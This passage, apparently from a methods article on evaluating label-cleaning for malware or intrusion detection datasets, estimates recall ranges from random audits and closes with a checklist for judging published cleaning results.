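The developer can therefore report a recall of about 53% to 84%, with a best estimate of 70%. Checking 1,000 records and finding 29 attacks would narrow the range to between 63% and 77%.

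Drawing all 200 records from the shared region would give a range of 62% to 79%, but that range is valid only if no attacks are hidden elsewhere.

An audit that finds no attacks doesn't rule out missed ones. If none of 200 random records were an attack, h could still be as high as 137 at 95% confidence. With the same K and M, the developer could then claim a recall of at least 81%. All these ranges assume the investigators recognise every attack they check.

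### Checklist for a published cleaning result

1. **Where did the test labels come from?** Look for evidence that the attacker's disguise couldn't change. A vote among antivirus vendors, such as the one behind Wu and colleagues' Android labels, may repeat the mistakes that the cleaning is supposed to fix.
2. **Did the researchers clean or filter the test set?** If they removed uncertain records, look for the number removed and the results with those records included.
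3. **Which labels did they flip?** The paper should state whether the errors affected old or new data, one class or both, and random records or a particular kind of attack.
4. **Were most labels wrong for any kind of attack?** A low overall noise rate can hide this. If every group kept mostly correct labels, the experiment didn't test the damage that imitation can do.
5. **Does the paper report recall on attacks that resemble benign records?** Check how many there were, since one attack in a group of ten changes recall by ten points.
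6. **What happened to correct labels?** The paper should count how many the method changed or removed, especially on attacks that resemble benign records.
7. **Is the comparison fair?** Look for a plain detector trained on the uncleaned labels, with the same features and false-positive rate.
8. **How many attacks could be hidden among the benign test labels?** Without a random audit, treat the published recall as recall on the attacks that somebody has already identified.
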